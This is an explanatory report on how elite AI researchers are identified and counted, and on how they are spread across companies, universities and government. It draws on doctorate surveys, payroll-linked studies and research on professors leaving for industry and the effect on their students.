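# Where elite AI researchers work: companies, universities and government

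## Who counts as an elite AI researcher and how they are counted

An AI researcher is someone who does original technical work on artificial intelligence, such as inventing a training method, building a model or studying how models behave. They work in three sectors. Companies range from Google and Alibaba to startups with a dozen staff. Universities employ professors, postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, and governments employ researchers in testing institutes, military laboratories and intelligence agencies. Which sector researchers work in matters most at the top of the field, because few people know how to build or test the strongest systems, and a government that employs none of them has to rely on another employer that does.

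Those systems are called *frontier models*, meaning the most capable general AI models at a given time. The companies that train them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and DeepSeek, are called *frontier developers*. Governments have defined these terms more exactly, but in different ways. The California Legislature's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) regulates frontier developers, which a California State Assembly analysis of the bill identifies by the extraordinary amount of computing power they use. A US executive order of June 2026 uses a model's abilities instead. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *Executive Order Creates Voluntary Regulatory Regime of Frontier AI Models*, agencies set up classified tests of what models can do in cyber operations, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which ones count as "covered frontier models".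 Measuring how well a model hacks takes people who understand both models and hacking, whereas a developer can add up its own computing use.

The order also lets companies give the government access to a covered model up to 30 days before wider release, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026). An agency can use that time for *pre-deployment evaluation*, testing a model for dangerous abilities or behavior before the public gets it. When a model fails to break into a test network, the evaluator has to judge whether it lacks the skill or had poor tools and instructions. People who have trained or attacked similar models are better able to tell. An agency without them can take the developer's word for it or pay an outside organization to test the model.

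The total headcount of a government AI office can overstate how many *technical staff* it has, meaning people who build, test or study AI systems themselves. The total also includes lawyers, policy advisers and administrators, who may be just as necessary but don't do that work.

### Papers, pay and model credits

"Elite" has no agreed meaning here. Studies use at least three measures, and each one picks out different people.

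The most familiar way to identify elite researchers is by their publications. *Have Top Chinese AI Researchers Stayed in the United States?* (Sheehan and Zhuang, 2025) reuses a sample of 675 researchers with papers at the 2019 meeting of NeurIPS, perhaps the field's leading conference, and treats all of them as top-tier. This test is fairly generous, because NeurIPS accepts about 20 percent of submissions and a graduate student with one accepted paper counts the same as the founder of a subfield.

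Citation counts, the number of times later papers refer to a researcher's work, distinguish researchers more finely, but they are heavily skewed. In *A Deep Peek into DeepSeek AI's Talent and Implications for US Innovation*, Zegart and Johnston (2025) looked up the 265 people listed as authors on the safety document that OpenAI published with its o1 model. They average 4,403 citations each, but the median is 338. A few famous researchers raise the average, and the typical contributor to one of the most important models of its day has far too few citations to make a list of highly cited scientists.

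Citations also accumulate only after the work is published. Zegart and Johnston's first count of authors at DeepSeek, the Chinese frontier developer, found a median of 249 citations per author. In June 2026 an update from the Hoover Institution put the median at 681. The pool of authors had also changed, from 223 people to 356, but the update attributes part of the rise to how quickly other researchers cited DeepSeek's own 2025 papers, which means some of these people came to count as "elite" only after they had done the work.

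Economists tend to prefer pay as the measure of who is elite. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) links payroll records to the publications of 42,000 researchers and looks at the top 1 percent of earners. It ranks academics and non-academics separately, so a top academic earner is elite relative to other academics. Where Census Bureau confidentiality rules forbid figures on very small groups, it uses the top 10 percent instead. Pay can reflect skills that never appear in a paper, but it also reflects how rich the employer is. A civil servant on a fixed pay scale cannot enter the top 1 percent of the whole field, however good they are.

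The remaining measure is authorship of a leading model, which requires deciding who did the research. Zegart and Johnston's first study covers all 223 people whom DeepSeek credited on five papers, including some who labeled data or worked on business and compliance. The paper on DeepSeek's V3 model lists 197 authors, 148 of them under research and engineering. The paper on its R1 reasoning model lists 194 and marks 18 as core contributors. Thirty-one people appear on all five papers. The team "behind DeepSeek" could therefore have 18, 31, 148 or 223 members, and the choice can affect claims about where its elite trained or worked.

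An invented roster of ten people shows how far the measures can diverge.

| Person | Employer | Citations | Pay last year | Credited on a leading model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senior professor | University | 42,000 | $290,000 | No |
| Younger professor | University | 18,000 | $220,000 | No |
| Postdoctoral researcher | University | 400 | $75,000 | No |
| Research director | Company | 25,000 | $3,100,000 | No |
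| Engineer without a doctorate | Company | 150 | $2,400,000 | Yes |
| Experienced researcher | Company | 900 | $1,600,000 | Yes |
| Recent hire | Company | 60 | $700,000 | Yes |
| Data annotator | Company | 0 | $70,000 | Yes |
| Startup founder | Company | 3,000 | $150,000 | No |
| Model tester | Government | 1,200 | $180,000 | No |

The three most cited people in the table are the two professors and the research director, so by citations universities employ two-thirds of the elite. The three best paid are the research director, the engineer and the experienced researcher, none of whom works at a university. Four people are credited on models, all of them at companies, and one is the data annotator. Nobody is on all three lists. The founder is on none of them, because a founder's wealth is in shares rather than salary. The government tester is also on none, but might be the most useful person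 in the table to a government worried about dangerous models.

Some of this tilt toward companies comes from the measure used. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) uses a list of notable models that the research group Epoch AI curates by hand. Of the 95 models on the list for 2025, companies alone produced 87 and universities alone produced one. Defining the elite as the people who build these models therefore largely guarantees that most of them will work at companies. That definition may still be the right one for asking who could build the next notable model, provided annotators and business staff are excluded, but it is a poor one for asking who trains the next generation of researchers.

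### Stock and flow

A *stock* is the number of researchers in a sector on a given date. A *flow* is the number who move over a period, usually a year. The *transition rate* is the percentage of academic AI researchers who move to a non-academic employer in a year.

A small yearly flow of researchers from universities to companies can add up to a large shift. Suppose a country has 1,000 AI researchers, 600 at universities and 400 at companies, and 4 percent of the academics leave for companies each year. In the first year 24 people leave, a change few would notice. If nobody returns and nobody new enters the field, the number left at universities after *n* years is 600 × 0.96ⁿ. After ten years, 399 remain, and the universities' share has fallen from 60 percent to about 40 percent.

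If 1 percent of company researchers return to a university each year, the number of academics falls more slowly, to about 440 after ten years instead of 399. It keeps falling toward 200, the level at which 8 people leave and 8 return each year.

New entrants can change the share of researchers at universities and companies even when nobody changes jobs. If universities start with 600 researchers and companies with 400, and each year 20 graduates join universities and 30 join companies, then after ten years universities have 800 researchers and companies have 700. The number at universities has grown by a third, but their share has fallen from 60 percent to 53. Reports can therefore accurately describe academic AI as growing or declining, depending on whether they use the number of researchers or the share.

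Stanford HAI measures movement between countries by *net flow*, which is arrivals minus departures. Net flow doesn't show how many people moved. A net gain of 10 could mean that 10 people came and none left, or that 500 came and 490 left. Tracking named individuals avoids this problem. Sheehan and Zhuang took the 100 people in their 2019 sample who had studied in China as undergraduates and were doing research at US institutions, and looked up where each of them worked in 2025. This shows clearly who stayed, but it misses anyone who arrived after 2019 and anyone who would once have come but now doesn't.

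### Where the counts come from

**Surveys of new doctorates** record the first job after graduation. The National Academies' *Pathways to Doctoral Degrees in Computing* (2025) describes the two main American ones. The federal Survey of Earned Doctorates asks graduates about their plans, and more than 90 percent reply. The Computing Research Association's Taulbee Survey asks computing departments, which don't always know where their graduates went. In its 2025 results, published in *Doctoral Programs*, the type of employer is unknown for 578 of 2,093 people with new US doctorates, more than a quarter.

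In the Computing Research Association's *Taulbee Survey 2025*, 62 percent of departments and schools took part, up from 50 percent a year earlier, even though the number taking part fell from 157 to 141. The rate rose because the association's list of eligible units shrank from 314 to 226. The association warns that larger and more research-heavy departments may answer more regularly, and for most trends it now follows a fixed group that replied every year.

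The two surveys also define the sectors differently. NCSES, a federal statistics agency, counts a graduate who goes straight into self-employment as working in industry, while Taulbee counts the same person under "other". Both surveys miss later job changes, people with foreign doctorates and people without a doctorate. The last group is large, since by Stanford HAI's count only 42 percent of AI authors and inventors in the United States hold a PhD.

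**Publication records** list authors, institutions and dates, often going back decades and across borders. They work well for people who keep publishing. But Akcigit and colleagues point out that academics who move to companies publish much less, so they become harder to track just when researchers studying movement most need data on them. Government researchers on classified projects may never appear in the records.

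Shared names also cause errors. Zegart and Johnston relied on OpenAlex, an open catalog of research, which listed a children's hospital in Boston among the current US affiliations of DeepSeek authors. The catalog probably merged some DeepSeek authors with other researchers of the same name, although a few of the unexpected affiliations may be correct.

How much someone must publish to count greatly affects the totals. Akcigit and colleagues count only people whose most frequent field is AI or something close to it, and their 42,000 researchers span two decades. Stanford HAI's figures come from the data company Zeki, which looks for visible AI work such as papers, datasets and models. Zeki counts 220,520 people in the United States in 2025 alone and excludes China.

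Payroll records cover people even after they stop publishing, and show what they earn. The American records in Akcigit and colleagues' study come from state unemployment insurance systems and cover over 95 percent of private-sector employment, but they miss consulting income and some doctoral stipends. They also generally leave out federal civil servants, who have a separate unemployment program. The study labels every employer other than a university "industry", which would include hospitals, charities and state agencies, so the data are close to useless for counting government researchers. The study also leaves out engineers who have never published, because a person enters it only with a first paper.

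**Online profiles**, mostly on LinkedIn, are current and include people without doctorates or papers. But they are self-reported, and job titles are imprecise. An "AI researcher" can be someone who trains frontier models or adapts a chatbot for a bank. Coverage is thin in China and even thinner among people whose employers prefer them not to discuss their work publicly, including much of the intelligence community and some of the most secretive company teams.

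Agencies' own statements, in budgets, testimony, job advertisements and press releases, are often the only evidence on government employees. Agencies do not share a definition of whom to count. One agency's total may include policy staff, contractors and people on temporary postings from elsewhere, while another's covers only permanent technical staff. Intelligence agencies may publish nothing. An agency also has reasons to report a large number to look capable, or a small one to argue for more money. The most useful figure would be the number of technical staff on a stated date, but agencies do not reliably publish it.

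## Where new AI doctorates take their first jobs

Of the people who finished an AI doctorate in 2024 and took a job in the United States or Canada, nearly two-thirds went to a company, about a third stayed at a university and 2 percent joined a government. These figures come from the Taulbee survey of computing departments, run by the Computing Research Association (CRA). Stanford HAI uses the survey to compile a yearly series for its AI Index, starting with the class of 2010.

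| Class | Industry | Academia | Government | Total | Industry's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 76 | 72 | 6 | 154 | 49% |
| 2015 | 77 | 42 | 4 | 123 | 63% |
| 2020 | 153 | 61 | 5 | 219 | 70% |
| 2022 | 280 | 79 | 3 | 362 | 77% |
| 2023 | 278 | 103 | 7 | 388 | 72% |
| 2024 | 288 | 145 | 9 | 442 | 65% |

In 2010, companies and universities hired almost equal numbers of new AI PhDs. By 2022, the yearly total had grown by 208, and companies accounted for 204 of the increase. Universities hired only seven more in 2022 than in 2010, and had hired far fewer in between. In 2023 and 2024, universities accounted for most of the growth.

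Governments never hired more than nine of these graduates in a year. Stanford HAI describes a gradual rise in government's share, from 0.7 percent (two people) in 2021 to 2 percent (nine people) in 2024.

### Who is in the count

The totals are small partly because they exclude several groups of graduates. *Taulbee Survey 2024* (Siek and Batten, 2025) lists 545 people who earned doctorates in artificial intelligence or machine learning in the 2024 class. Of these, 24 took jobs outside the United States and Canada, and another 58 have no known location. Departments knew what kind of job 459 of the remaining 463 had.

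Of those 459, 62.75 percent went to industry, 31.59 percent to academia and 1.96 percent to government. Of the other 17 people (3.7 percent), eight were self-employed, five were unemployed and four were in the category "other". Stanford HAI includes all 459 in its chart of percentages but leaves out the 17 in its discussion, so the same chapter gives industry's share as both 62.75 percent and 65 percent.

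Taulbee's AI count leaves out some AI researchers. It lists robotics and computer vision as a separate specialty, with 107 doctorates in 2024. Another 545 doctorates, coincidentally the same number as in AI, went to people whose specialty is unknown, some of whom presumably work on AI too.

Broader definitions give much larger numbers. Fortune's *AI companies court AI PhDs with huge pay packages* (2025) counts 4,854 "AI-relevant" doctorates in mathematics and computer science for 2022, more than 13 times the Taulbee total for that year. Fortune also reports that 70 percent of AI-relevant doctorates took private-sector jobs in 2023. That figure is close to Taulbee's 72 percent, which is based on 388 people, and probably comes from the same survey, so multiplying it by 4,854 would not give a reliable estimate of private-sector hires.

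### A flat number and a falling share

Stanford HAI reports in *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) that the number of new AI doctorates rose 22 percent from 2022 to 2024 "but the share going to industry has stayed flat", and that all of the growth went to academia.

The total did rise 22 percent, from 362 to 442. But the number going to industry, not the share, stayed roughly flat, at 280 and then 288. The share fell from 77 percent to 65 percent, as Stanford HAI itself reports later in the chapter. Companies would have had to hire about 342 people in 2024 to keep their share.

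Universities took 66 of the 80 additional graduates, companies took eight and governments six, so "all of the growth" is also slightly too strong. The number of graduates going to academia nearly doubled, from 79 to 145, but academia's share rose by about half, from 22 percent to 33 percent. Stanford HAI's phrase "nearly doubling since 2022" is therefore again correct for the number but not for the share, which it was used to describe.

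The supply of new AI doctorates grew every year, but companies hired about as many as before, so their share fell. Universities took on most of the rest.

Commentators often quote different figures, with industry's share rising from 21 percent in 2004 to 73 percent in 2022. The 2022 figure is four points below the one in the table, possibly because the denominators differ. Our World in Data's *Employer of new AI PhDs in the United States and Canada*, which republishes an earlier edition of the series, counts only people who found work in government, academia or industry. On that basis, the 280 people who joined companies in 2022 are 77 percent of the total. Including about 22 people who were self-employed, unemployed or in other work would lower that share to 73 percent.

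The 2004 figure of 21 percent is harder to reconcile with Stanford HAI's current series, which starts in 2010 with industry already at 49 percent. Industry's share would have had to more than double in six years. That may have happened, but the early figures could also be low because they were calculated from a broader group of graduates. For the class of 2024, for example, industry's share drops to 57 percent when calculated from all 545 AI doctorates, including people who went abroad and people whose jobs are unknown. Consistent data show a clear rise in industry's share from 2010 onward, but the 21 percent starting point is much less certain.

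### Why universities took more of them

Some of the recent turn toward academia could be due to a change in which departments answered the survey. The total number taking part fell from 182 in 2022 to 157 in 2024. But Siek and Batten note that ten more US computer science departments reported their doctorates in 2024 than a year earlier, which alone would raise the count of graduates.

According to CRA, industry's share of new US computing doctorates in its fixed group of 63 departments and schools fell from 63.1 percent in 2022 to 60.0 percent in 2023 and 54.8 percent in 2024. The shift away from industry was therefore real, at least across computing as a whole. The full set of respondents shows a similar shift. Hazenbush (2024) reported in *Taulbee Survey Shows Record Number of Graduates and Strong Enrollment* that academia's share had reached a record low of 25.8 percent with the class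 of 2022. Two years later it was 38.7 percent.

The shift toward academia then largely reversed. In the fixed group, industry's share climbed back to 61.4 percent in 2025, while academia's fell from 40.1 percent to 33.1 percent. These figures cover all computing doctorates. AI specialists could have moved the other way, but that would be a little surprising, since they make up more than a quarter of new computing doctorates with a known specialty. Stanford HAI's series ends in 2024, and its description of the earlier shift as "reversing a decade-long trend" now looks premature.

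The best evidence on *why* graduates went to universities comes from the graduates' own answers to the federal Survey of Earned Doctorates. The 2022 and 2024 editions of NCSES's *Research doctorate recipients with definite postgraduation commitments, by major field of doctorate* give these numbers for people with computer and information science doctorates who had a job or research post lined up in the United States:

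| Destination | 2022 | 2024 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Postdoctoral post | 287 | 400 | +113 |
| Other academic job | 207 | 330 | +123 |
| Industry | 844 | 771 | −73 |
| Other, including government | 88 | 83 | −5 |

Postdoctoral posts, which are temporary research jobs for people who have just finished a doctorate, account for just under half of the academic growth. In AI, Siek and Batten's figures show that 62 of the 145 graduates who went into academia in 2024 became postdoctoral researchers in doctoral departments. Only 38 got tenure-track positions there, which can lead to a permanent professorship. Most of the rest took research or teaching jobs. Stanford HAI doesn't divide academic jobs by type, so it is unclear how much of the increase since 2022 was in postdoctoral posts for AI specialists.

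Universities were not attracting graduates with a general increase in permanent posts. In 2025 the Computing Research Association found fewer tenure-track faculty at every rank in the departments it follows, including 6.6 percent fewer assistant professors. However, the departments that responded expected to hire more of them the next year.

Some evidence also suggests that demand from companies weakened. The number of computing graduates with a company job lined up fell by 9 percent between the two federal surveys, even though more people were graduating. In the biological and biomedical sciences, company commitments among new doctorates fell by 37 percent, from 1,561 in 2022 to 988 in 2024. NCSES found that among graduates who had lined up something other than a postdoctoral post, industry's share had declined in every science and engineering field since at least 2022. Causes specific to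 AI, such as students turning against the big laboratories, would not easily explain the decline among biologists.

None of this evidence measures vacancies directly. Falling starting pay would be another sign of weak demand, and employers projected lower salaries for computer science doctorates in both 2025 and 2026 (Ngo, 2026, *Computer science PhD salaries projected to drop again in 2026*). The signs are milder still for AI specialists, since companies hired about as many in 2024 as in 2022. Companies seem to have stopped expanding their intake of new AI doctorates, but not to have cut it.

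Timing could distort the federal figures. The survey records plans at a single moment, and NCSES reports that about 30 percent of science and engineering graduates who answered the question in 2024 had no definite commitment yet. In computing, the share of all graduates who reported a definite commitment fell from 71 percent in 2022 to 66 percent in 2024. If companies make offers later than universities do, the survey would understate the share of graduates who go into industry, and the gap would grow as fewer graduates report commitments.

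This problem affects the Taulbee Survey less, because departments answered between October 2024 and March 2025 about people who had graduated by the end of June 2024. The departments reported the same shift toward academia, so timing is unlikely to be the main explanation. Most plausibly, the number of doctorates kept rising while company hiring stalled, and universities took on the extra graduates, often in temporary jobs.

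### What graduates wanted from a job

Graduates' preferences might also have changed, but there is no recent survey to show it. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published a survey of these preferences in 2020, before the boom in large language models. It covers 254 people with recent AI doctorates from top-ranking US universities.

Of the graduates surveyed, 80 percent said they had intended to enter US academia when they finished their degree, and 60 percent the US private sector, so many had been open to both. Yet in the years before the survey, about two-thirds of new AI doctorates in the Taulbee series went to companies. Some of them would probably have taken a good university job if one had come up. If so, the shift toward universities in 2023 and 2024 did not require graduates' preferences to change. It may have been enough that a few more professors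 had money for a postdoctoral researcher, or that a few company offers were less generous.

Government was less popular, but 31 percent of the graduates would consider it for a future job, compared with 75 percent for academia and 68 percent for a large company. The graduates cared most about opportunities for growth, professional culture, technical challenge and ownership of their research. Between 64 and 70 percent called each of these extremely important, and they rated government jobs below both academic and private ones on all four. Salary was not among these top four priorities, although international graduates mentioned it more often than US citizens did.

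Part of the gap between the 31 percent who would consider government and the 2 percent who go there is that people can consider a job without committing to it. Citizenship is probably another part, since most US federal jobs are open only to citizens and, by Stanford HAI's broader count, 55 percent of people who earned AI software doctorates in the United States in 2024 were nonresidents.

### What a first job leaves out

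The survey records only first jobs, so a person who takes a postdoctoral post in 2024 and joins OpenAI in 2026 is still counted as an academic hire. Stanford HAI argues that the recent rise in academic jobs "challenges the narrative" of a brain drain from universities. The rise does show that universities can still attract new graduates, and they hired twice as many in 2024 as in 2010. But a brain drain is mostly about people who already work at universities, and the survey doesn't measure whether professors are leaving.

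Taulbee also doesn't measure graduates' ability, so it can't show where the best ones went. The industry column combines different kinds of jobs. Of the 288 AI graduates who went to companies in 2024, 213 took research positions, 59 took non-research positions, two became postdoctoral researchers and 14 had jobs of unknown type. Because the series doesn't name employers, readers can't work out how many new doctorates joined frontier developers, which is what a government worried about those developers' models would most want to know.

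People without doctorates are the largest group missing from data on new doctorates. By Stanford HAI's broad count, US universities awarded about 95,000 master's degrees and roughly 6,000 doctorates in AI software fields in 2024. The number of master's degrees had grown 82 percent since 2022. Most master's graduates will not become researchers, but if one in 16 did, they would match the number of new doctorates.

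Data on how often companies hire researchers without a doctorate are poor. The recruitment firm Burtch Works' *Overview & Outlook* (2026) reports that 21 percent of AI professionals had only a bachelor's degree in 2026, up from 8 percent in 2025, while the share with a PhD fell from 27 percent to 24 percent. It is hard to believe that the bachelor's-only share of the whole workforce nearly tripled in one year, and some of the rise may come from a change in whom the firm counted. "AI professional" is also a much wider category than researcher. The figures fit the idea that employers now care less about degrees, but they are weak evidence about hiring at OpenAI, Anthropic or Google.

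## Academics who leave for companies

Akcigit and colleagues followed their 42,000 researchers from employer to employer between 2001 and 2021. The share working in industry rose from 48 percent in 2001 to 68 percent in 2019.

Matching papers to payrolls was the hard part, because papers list an author's name and institution but not a date of birth or home address. For each author in Microsoft Academic Graph, a catalog of publications, Akcigit and colleagues searched Census Bureau records for people with the same name living within 50 miles of the author's institution. The search often found several people, and they kept the one who had been on the institution's payroll within two years of the paper's publication. This procedure matched 63 percent of author-and-paper pairs. That rate hardly changed over the two decades, so changes in the matching probably didn't create the trend.

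### How fast people leave

The share of academics leaving for companies each year rose from 2.2 percent around 2010 to 3.4 percent in 2021. Among academics under 40 it reached 6.6 percent, six times the rate for older academics. The table shows what share of academics would have left after ten years if each rate held steady and nobody came back.

| Academics | Yearly rate | Gone after ten years |
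|---|---|---|
| All, around 2010 | 2.2% | 20% |
| All, 2021 | 3.4% | 29% |
| Under 40, 2021 | 6.6% | 49% |
| 40 and over, 2021 | 1.1% | 10% |

The figure for the under-40s is too high for any real group, because people become less likely to leave after they turn 40. Some who leave also return. Akcigit and colleagues found that roughly 70 percent remained in industry within five years of leaving, and presumably most of the others went back to a university. Counting only that 70 percent as lost would lower the 29 percent in the table to about 21 percent.

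Industry's share of AI researchers rose mostly because companies took on more new people than universities did, and less because academics left. By the study's rounded counts, 28,000 of the 42,000 researchers worked in industry at some point and 20,500 worked in academia, so about 6,500 did both. More than three-quarters of the industry researchers never appear with a university as their main employer. Many of them had probably been doctoral students on stipends that don't appear in payroll records, but they didn't give up an academic job. The number of AI researchers at universities also roughly tripled, from 3,800 in the early 2000s to 12,000 around 2020.

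After 2017, the yearly rate at which academics under 40 left for large, established firms rose from 2.6 to 3.8 percent, while the rate for all other employers stayed at 2.6 percent. Akcigit and colleagues, who define large, established firms as those more than 20 years old with more than 1,000 employees, connect the rise to a 2017 paper in which Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind today's large language models. Transformers improve with more data and computing power, which large firms had.

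That is plausible, but the evidence for it is mostly timing, which the 20-year cutoff may have affected. Google was founded in 1998, so depending on how the Census Bureau records its age, an academic who joined in 2015 could count as going to a young firm and one who joined in 2019 as going to an established one. Facebook, founded in 2004, would have counted as young throughout. The move toward big technology companies may therefore have started before 2017.

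### Students, hospitals and professors

The 3.4 percent departure rate covers doctoral students and postdoctoral researchers as well as professors. A doctoral student who has published a paper and holds a paid research assistantship counts as an academic, and counts as a departure after graduating and joining Amazon. So does a postdoctoral researcher whose contract has run out. Akcigit and colleagues suspect that a growing share of students and adjuncts (teachers on short contracts) helps explain why average academic pay fell. Some of the high rate among the under-40s comes from people finishing their training, which surveys of first jobs also measure.

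The study defines industry broadly, so not everyone it counts as leaving for industry joined a company. Academics over 45 who left were much less likely than younger ones to join information companies, and tended to go into health care and social assistance instead. A medical-imaging researcher who moved from a university's payroll to a hospital's would count as having gone to industry, even if they kept the same office.

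Gofman and Jin (2022) made the best count that covers only professors, in *Artificial Intelligence, Education, and Entrepreneurship*. They searched LinkedIn for tenured and tenure-track AI professors at North American universities, and found 211 who took a company job or founded a start-up between 2004 and 2018. Of these, 141 left their universities completely and 70 kept a post there. Companies hired 149, and the other 62 founded start-ups. Only one professor made the move in 2004, compared with 40 in 2017 and 40 in 2018.

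Gofman and Jin's LinkedIn sample covered about 71 percent of the AI professors at the four universities they checked, so the true number of professors who left may be closer to 300. That is still small next to the payroll figures, which imply about 400 departures in a single year (3.4 percent of 12,000 academics), so professors are evidently a minority of the academics who leave. The average university in Gofman and Jin's sample lost about 1 percent of its AI professors a year, close to the payroll study's 1.1 percent for academics aged 40 and over.

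The professors who left were increasingly prominent, however. At universities that lost any AI professors in a given year, those who left accounted for about 5 percent of citations to the AI faculty between 2005 and 2011, and almost 19 percent in 2018. Google and its subsidiary DeepMind hired 22 of them, Amazon 16 and Microsoft 12. Carnegie Mellon University lost 16, all with tenure.

### The effect on students

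Gofman and Jin used start-ups to measure whether these departures hurt students. They identified 504 people who graduated from 84 North American universities between 2010 and 2018 and then founded AI companies. They compared universities that lost many AI professors with those that lost few, controlling for permanent differences between universities and for changes common to all of them.

The effect came mainly from tenured professors who had left four to six years before the students graduated. When an extra 1.2 percent of a university's AI faculty (one standard deviation) left in each of those years, nearly 5 percent fewer of its graduates founded AI companies. Its graduates' AI start-ups also raised 20 percent less early funding, or about $1.66 million less each. The drop in funding is substantial, but the drop in founders is small in absolute terms, because the average university produced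 only about two AI founders every three years.

These are correlations, and a declining university could lose both its best professors and its most enterprising students without one loss causing the other. Gofman and Jin's main evidence against this is that the departures had no statistically significant effect on other information technology start-ups from the same universities. A weak local economy is also an unlikely cause, since 87 percent of the AI founders started their companies in a different city from their university.

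The harm was greater for students who graduated four to six years after a professor left, most of whom had enrolled too late to learn from that professor. It was smaller for those who graduated one to three years after the departure, many of whom had already had some contact with the professor. This timing is consistent with a loss of teaching. The effect was also strongest for professors of deep learning (the use of many-layered neural networks), for the top ten computer science departments, and for students with master's degrees or doctorates. Gofman and Jin considered whether the best applicants had gone elsewhere, but affected universities continued to enroll as many doctoral students with prestigious fellowships as before.

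Comparing AI start-ups with others does not clearly show that the fall in the number of founders was specific to AI. When tenured professors left four to six years before students graduated, the estimated effect on non-AI founders was about three-quarters as large as the effect on AI founders. The non-AI estimate is not statistically significant, largely because it is so imprecise, so a general decline at the affected universities remains possible. For funding, the effect was large for AI start-ups and almost zero for others. Funding is therefore better evidence that students lost something specific to AI, although it rests on only 238 founder-start-up pairs.

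### What leavers produce afterward

Akcigit and colleagues compared academics who moved to industry with academics who moved between universities. Changing jobs disrupts anyone's work, so comparing only the leavers' work before and after their move would be misleading. The study used moves made between 2004 and 2018, and compared people of the same age, in the same field and in the same year. It excluded the year just before each move, when people may be busy looking for a job, and included only leavers who stayed outside academia for at least four years.

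Three years after the move, those who went to industry were publishing about 64 percent fewer papers than they would have if their output had followed that of the university movers. Their patents were up by 530 percent, but from a much smaller base. They had started at about 2.1 papers and 0.06 patents a year, so the changes amount to about 1.3 fewer papers and 0.3 more patents a year per researcher.

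The patent estimate is also very uncertain. Based on the study's standard errors, the increase could plausibly be anywhere from about 120 to 1,700 percent, whereas the fall in papers is between 57 and 71 percent. We can safely conclude that leavers patent more, but the 530 percent figure is only a rough estimate.

The method removes fixed differences between people, such as talent or a lasting taste for applied work, and anything that affects all researchers of the same age and field in a given year. It can't remove the effect of a change of mind. A professor who has grown tired of writing papers may join a company for that reason, and would have published less anyway. Before the move, the two groups' output followed similar trends, which is reassuring, but their levels differed. The university movers had been publishing 3.4 papers a year. Some of them may also have moved to better-equipped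 departments that helped them publish more, which would widen the gap.

In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) found a similar drop using different data. They compared computer scientists who joined one of six firms (Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, IBM, Meta and Microsoft) with others who took tenure-track jobs. Five years later, those at the six firms were publishing 57 percent fewer papers relative to the tenure-track group. The drop was 46 percent for AI papers and 65 percent for the rest of computer science. The economists estimate that about 1,050 fewer AI papers are published each year as a result.

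Miserocchi and colleagues are rightly cautious about that number. The people who joined the six firms had been publishing more than the tenure-track group, especially in AI, and their output was rising faster. The estimate is too low if they would have kept up that pace at a university, but too high if they were publishing hard to attract an offer. Akcigit and colleagues found instead that leavers had been publishing less than those who stayed in academia before they left, probably because their "industry" includes every hospital and consulting firm, while Miserocchi and colleagues looked only at employers that compete for the most productive researchers.

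### Whom companies choose

Miserocchi and colleagues also found that top firms pick out academics who have just done well, mostly early in their careers. The International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading AI conference, publishes referees' scores for both accepted and rejected papers. Whether a paper with middling scores is accepted depends partly on the editor. The economists compared accepted authors with rejected ones who had similar scores and careers, and found that acceptance raised the chance of moving to one of the six firms by 4.4 percentage points. For students and postdoctoral researchers, the effect grew to 9.4 points after three years, and for established academics it was about 2 points.

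*The private sector is hoarding AI researchers* (Jurowetzki, Hain and colleagues, 2025) similarly found, from publication records, that young, highly cited scholars at leading institutions were the most likely to leave. *Why Sky-High Pay for AI Researchers Is Bad for the Future of Science* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) reports that, under the model behind this finding, a top-cited researcher five years into a career is 100 times more likely to leave in the next year than a ten-year veteran with average citations. This ratio compares two extreme profiles and doesn't show how many people fit either one or how likely they are to leave. Their chances of leaving could be 5 percent and 0.05 percent, for example, or 0.5 percent and 0.005 percent.

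Evidence conflicts on the quality of academics' work after they leave for companies. Jurowetzki and colleagues found that it tends to become less novel and have less impact. According to Miserocchi and colleagues, an earlier study led by Jurowetzki, *The Privatization of AI Research(-ers)* (2021), found that citations rose after a move, but only temporarily. Miserocchi and colleagues' own result is more favorable to companies. People who joined the six firms became more likely to publish an AI paper in the top tenth by citations, though less likely to do so in other areas of computer science, and less likely to publish anything that others cite at all.

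These findings may all be correct. The six firms have far more computing power than most employers, and they may publish only their strongest work. A broader sample of companies would include many where researchers gradually produce less public work.

There is less disagreement about novelty. *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research* (Liang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) compared 25 years of papers by type of team. All-industry teams were more likely to write highly cited papers and several times more likely to produce state-of-the-art models. Academic teams wrote most of the papers, and their work was more unusual. Liang and colleagues found that the pattern held after they controlled for subfield, team size, seniority and prestige. This doesn't prove that moving to a company makes a researcher less original, but it fits what Jurowetzki and colleagues found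 when they followed people who moved.

### Working for both

A professor can also join a company without leaving the university. A third of the 211 professors Gofman and Jin counted did this. In the payroll data, the share of AI academics with a second job outside higher education rose from 9.9 percent in 2001–2016 to 11.5 percent in 2017–2021, while the share among scientists in general barely changed. The true shares are probably higher, since payroll records miss consulting work.

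Dual appointments have since become more common, according to academics interviewed by the news site The Information, whose reporting Parekh quotes at length in *AI: The Commercial vs Academia war for AI Researchers*. Meta has let students in London, Paris and Tel Aviv work in its research laboratory while earning a doctorate at a local university, and some people from that program co-wrote the first paper on its Llama language model. Stanford is more reluctant to share its professors. Stefano Ermon, who teaches there, said the university wants people "to be 100% committed to academia."

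The main argument for such arrangements is access to resources. Graduate students often struggle to get the chips needed to train models, while the largest companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars a year on AI infrastructure. A professor with a company post can run experiments that no department could afford, and can see an idea put to use within months. Liang and colleagues found that joint university-company teams produced the most cited work, although it was less novel than that of purely academic teams.

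*The AI brain drain* (Gofman, 2021) reports follow-up research in which professors who left part-time did more harm to students' start-ups than those who left completely. Gofman suggests that professors with two jobs have less time for students and still occupy a post that the university could otherwise fill. They also tend to be the most prominent people in their departments, so the two groups are not fully comparable. When a professor left completely and the university hired someone with similar credentials, Gofman found no measurable effect on start-ups. Hiring a less qualified replacement made the damage worse. Gofman's post gives no figures, but if the findings are right, the harm depends less on how many professors leave than on whether universities can find equally good replacements.

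A replacement can take over a departed professor's teaching, but the papers that professor would have written are still lost. Linux Foundation's *From Campus to Community Part Two* points to Spark and Ray, two widely used systems for spreading computation across many machines, as products of an open research culture that is now becoming secretive. Many researchers seem to dislike this secrecy. Sanders and Schneier cite evidence that companies that allow publication can pay researchers about 20 percent less than companies that forbid it.

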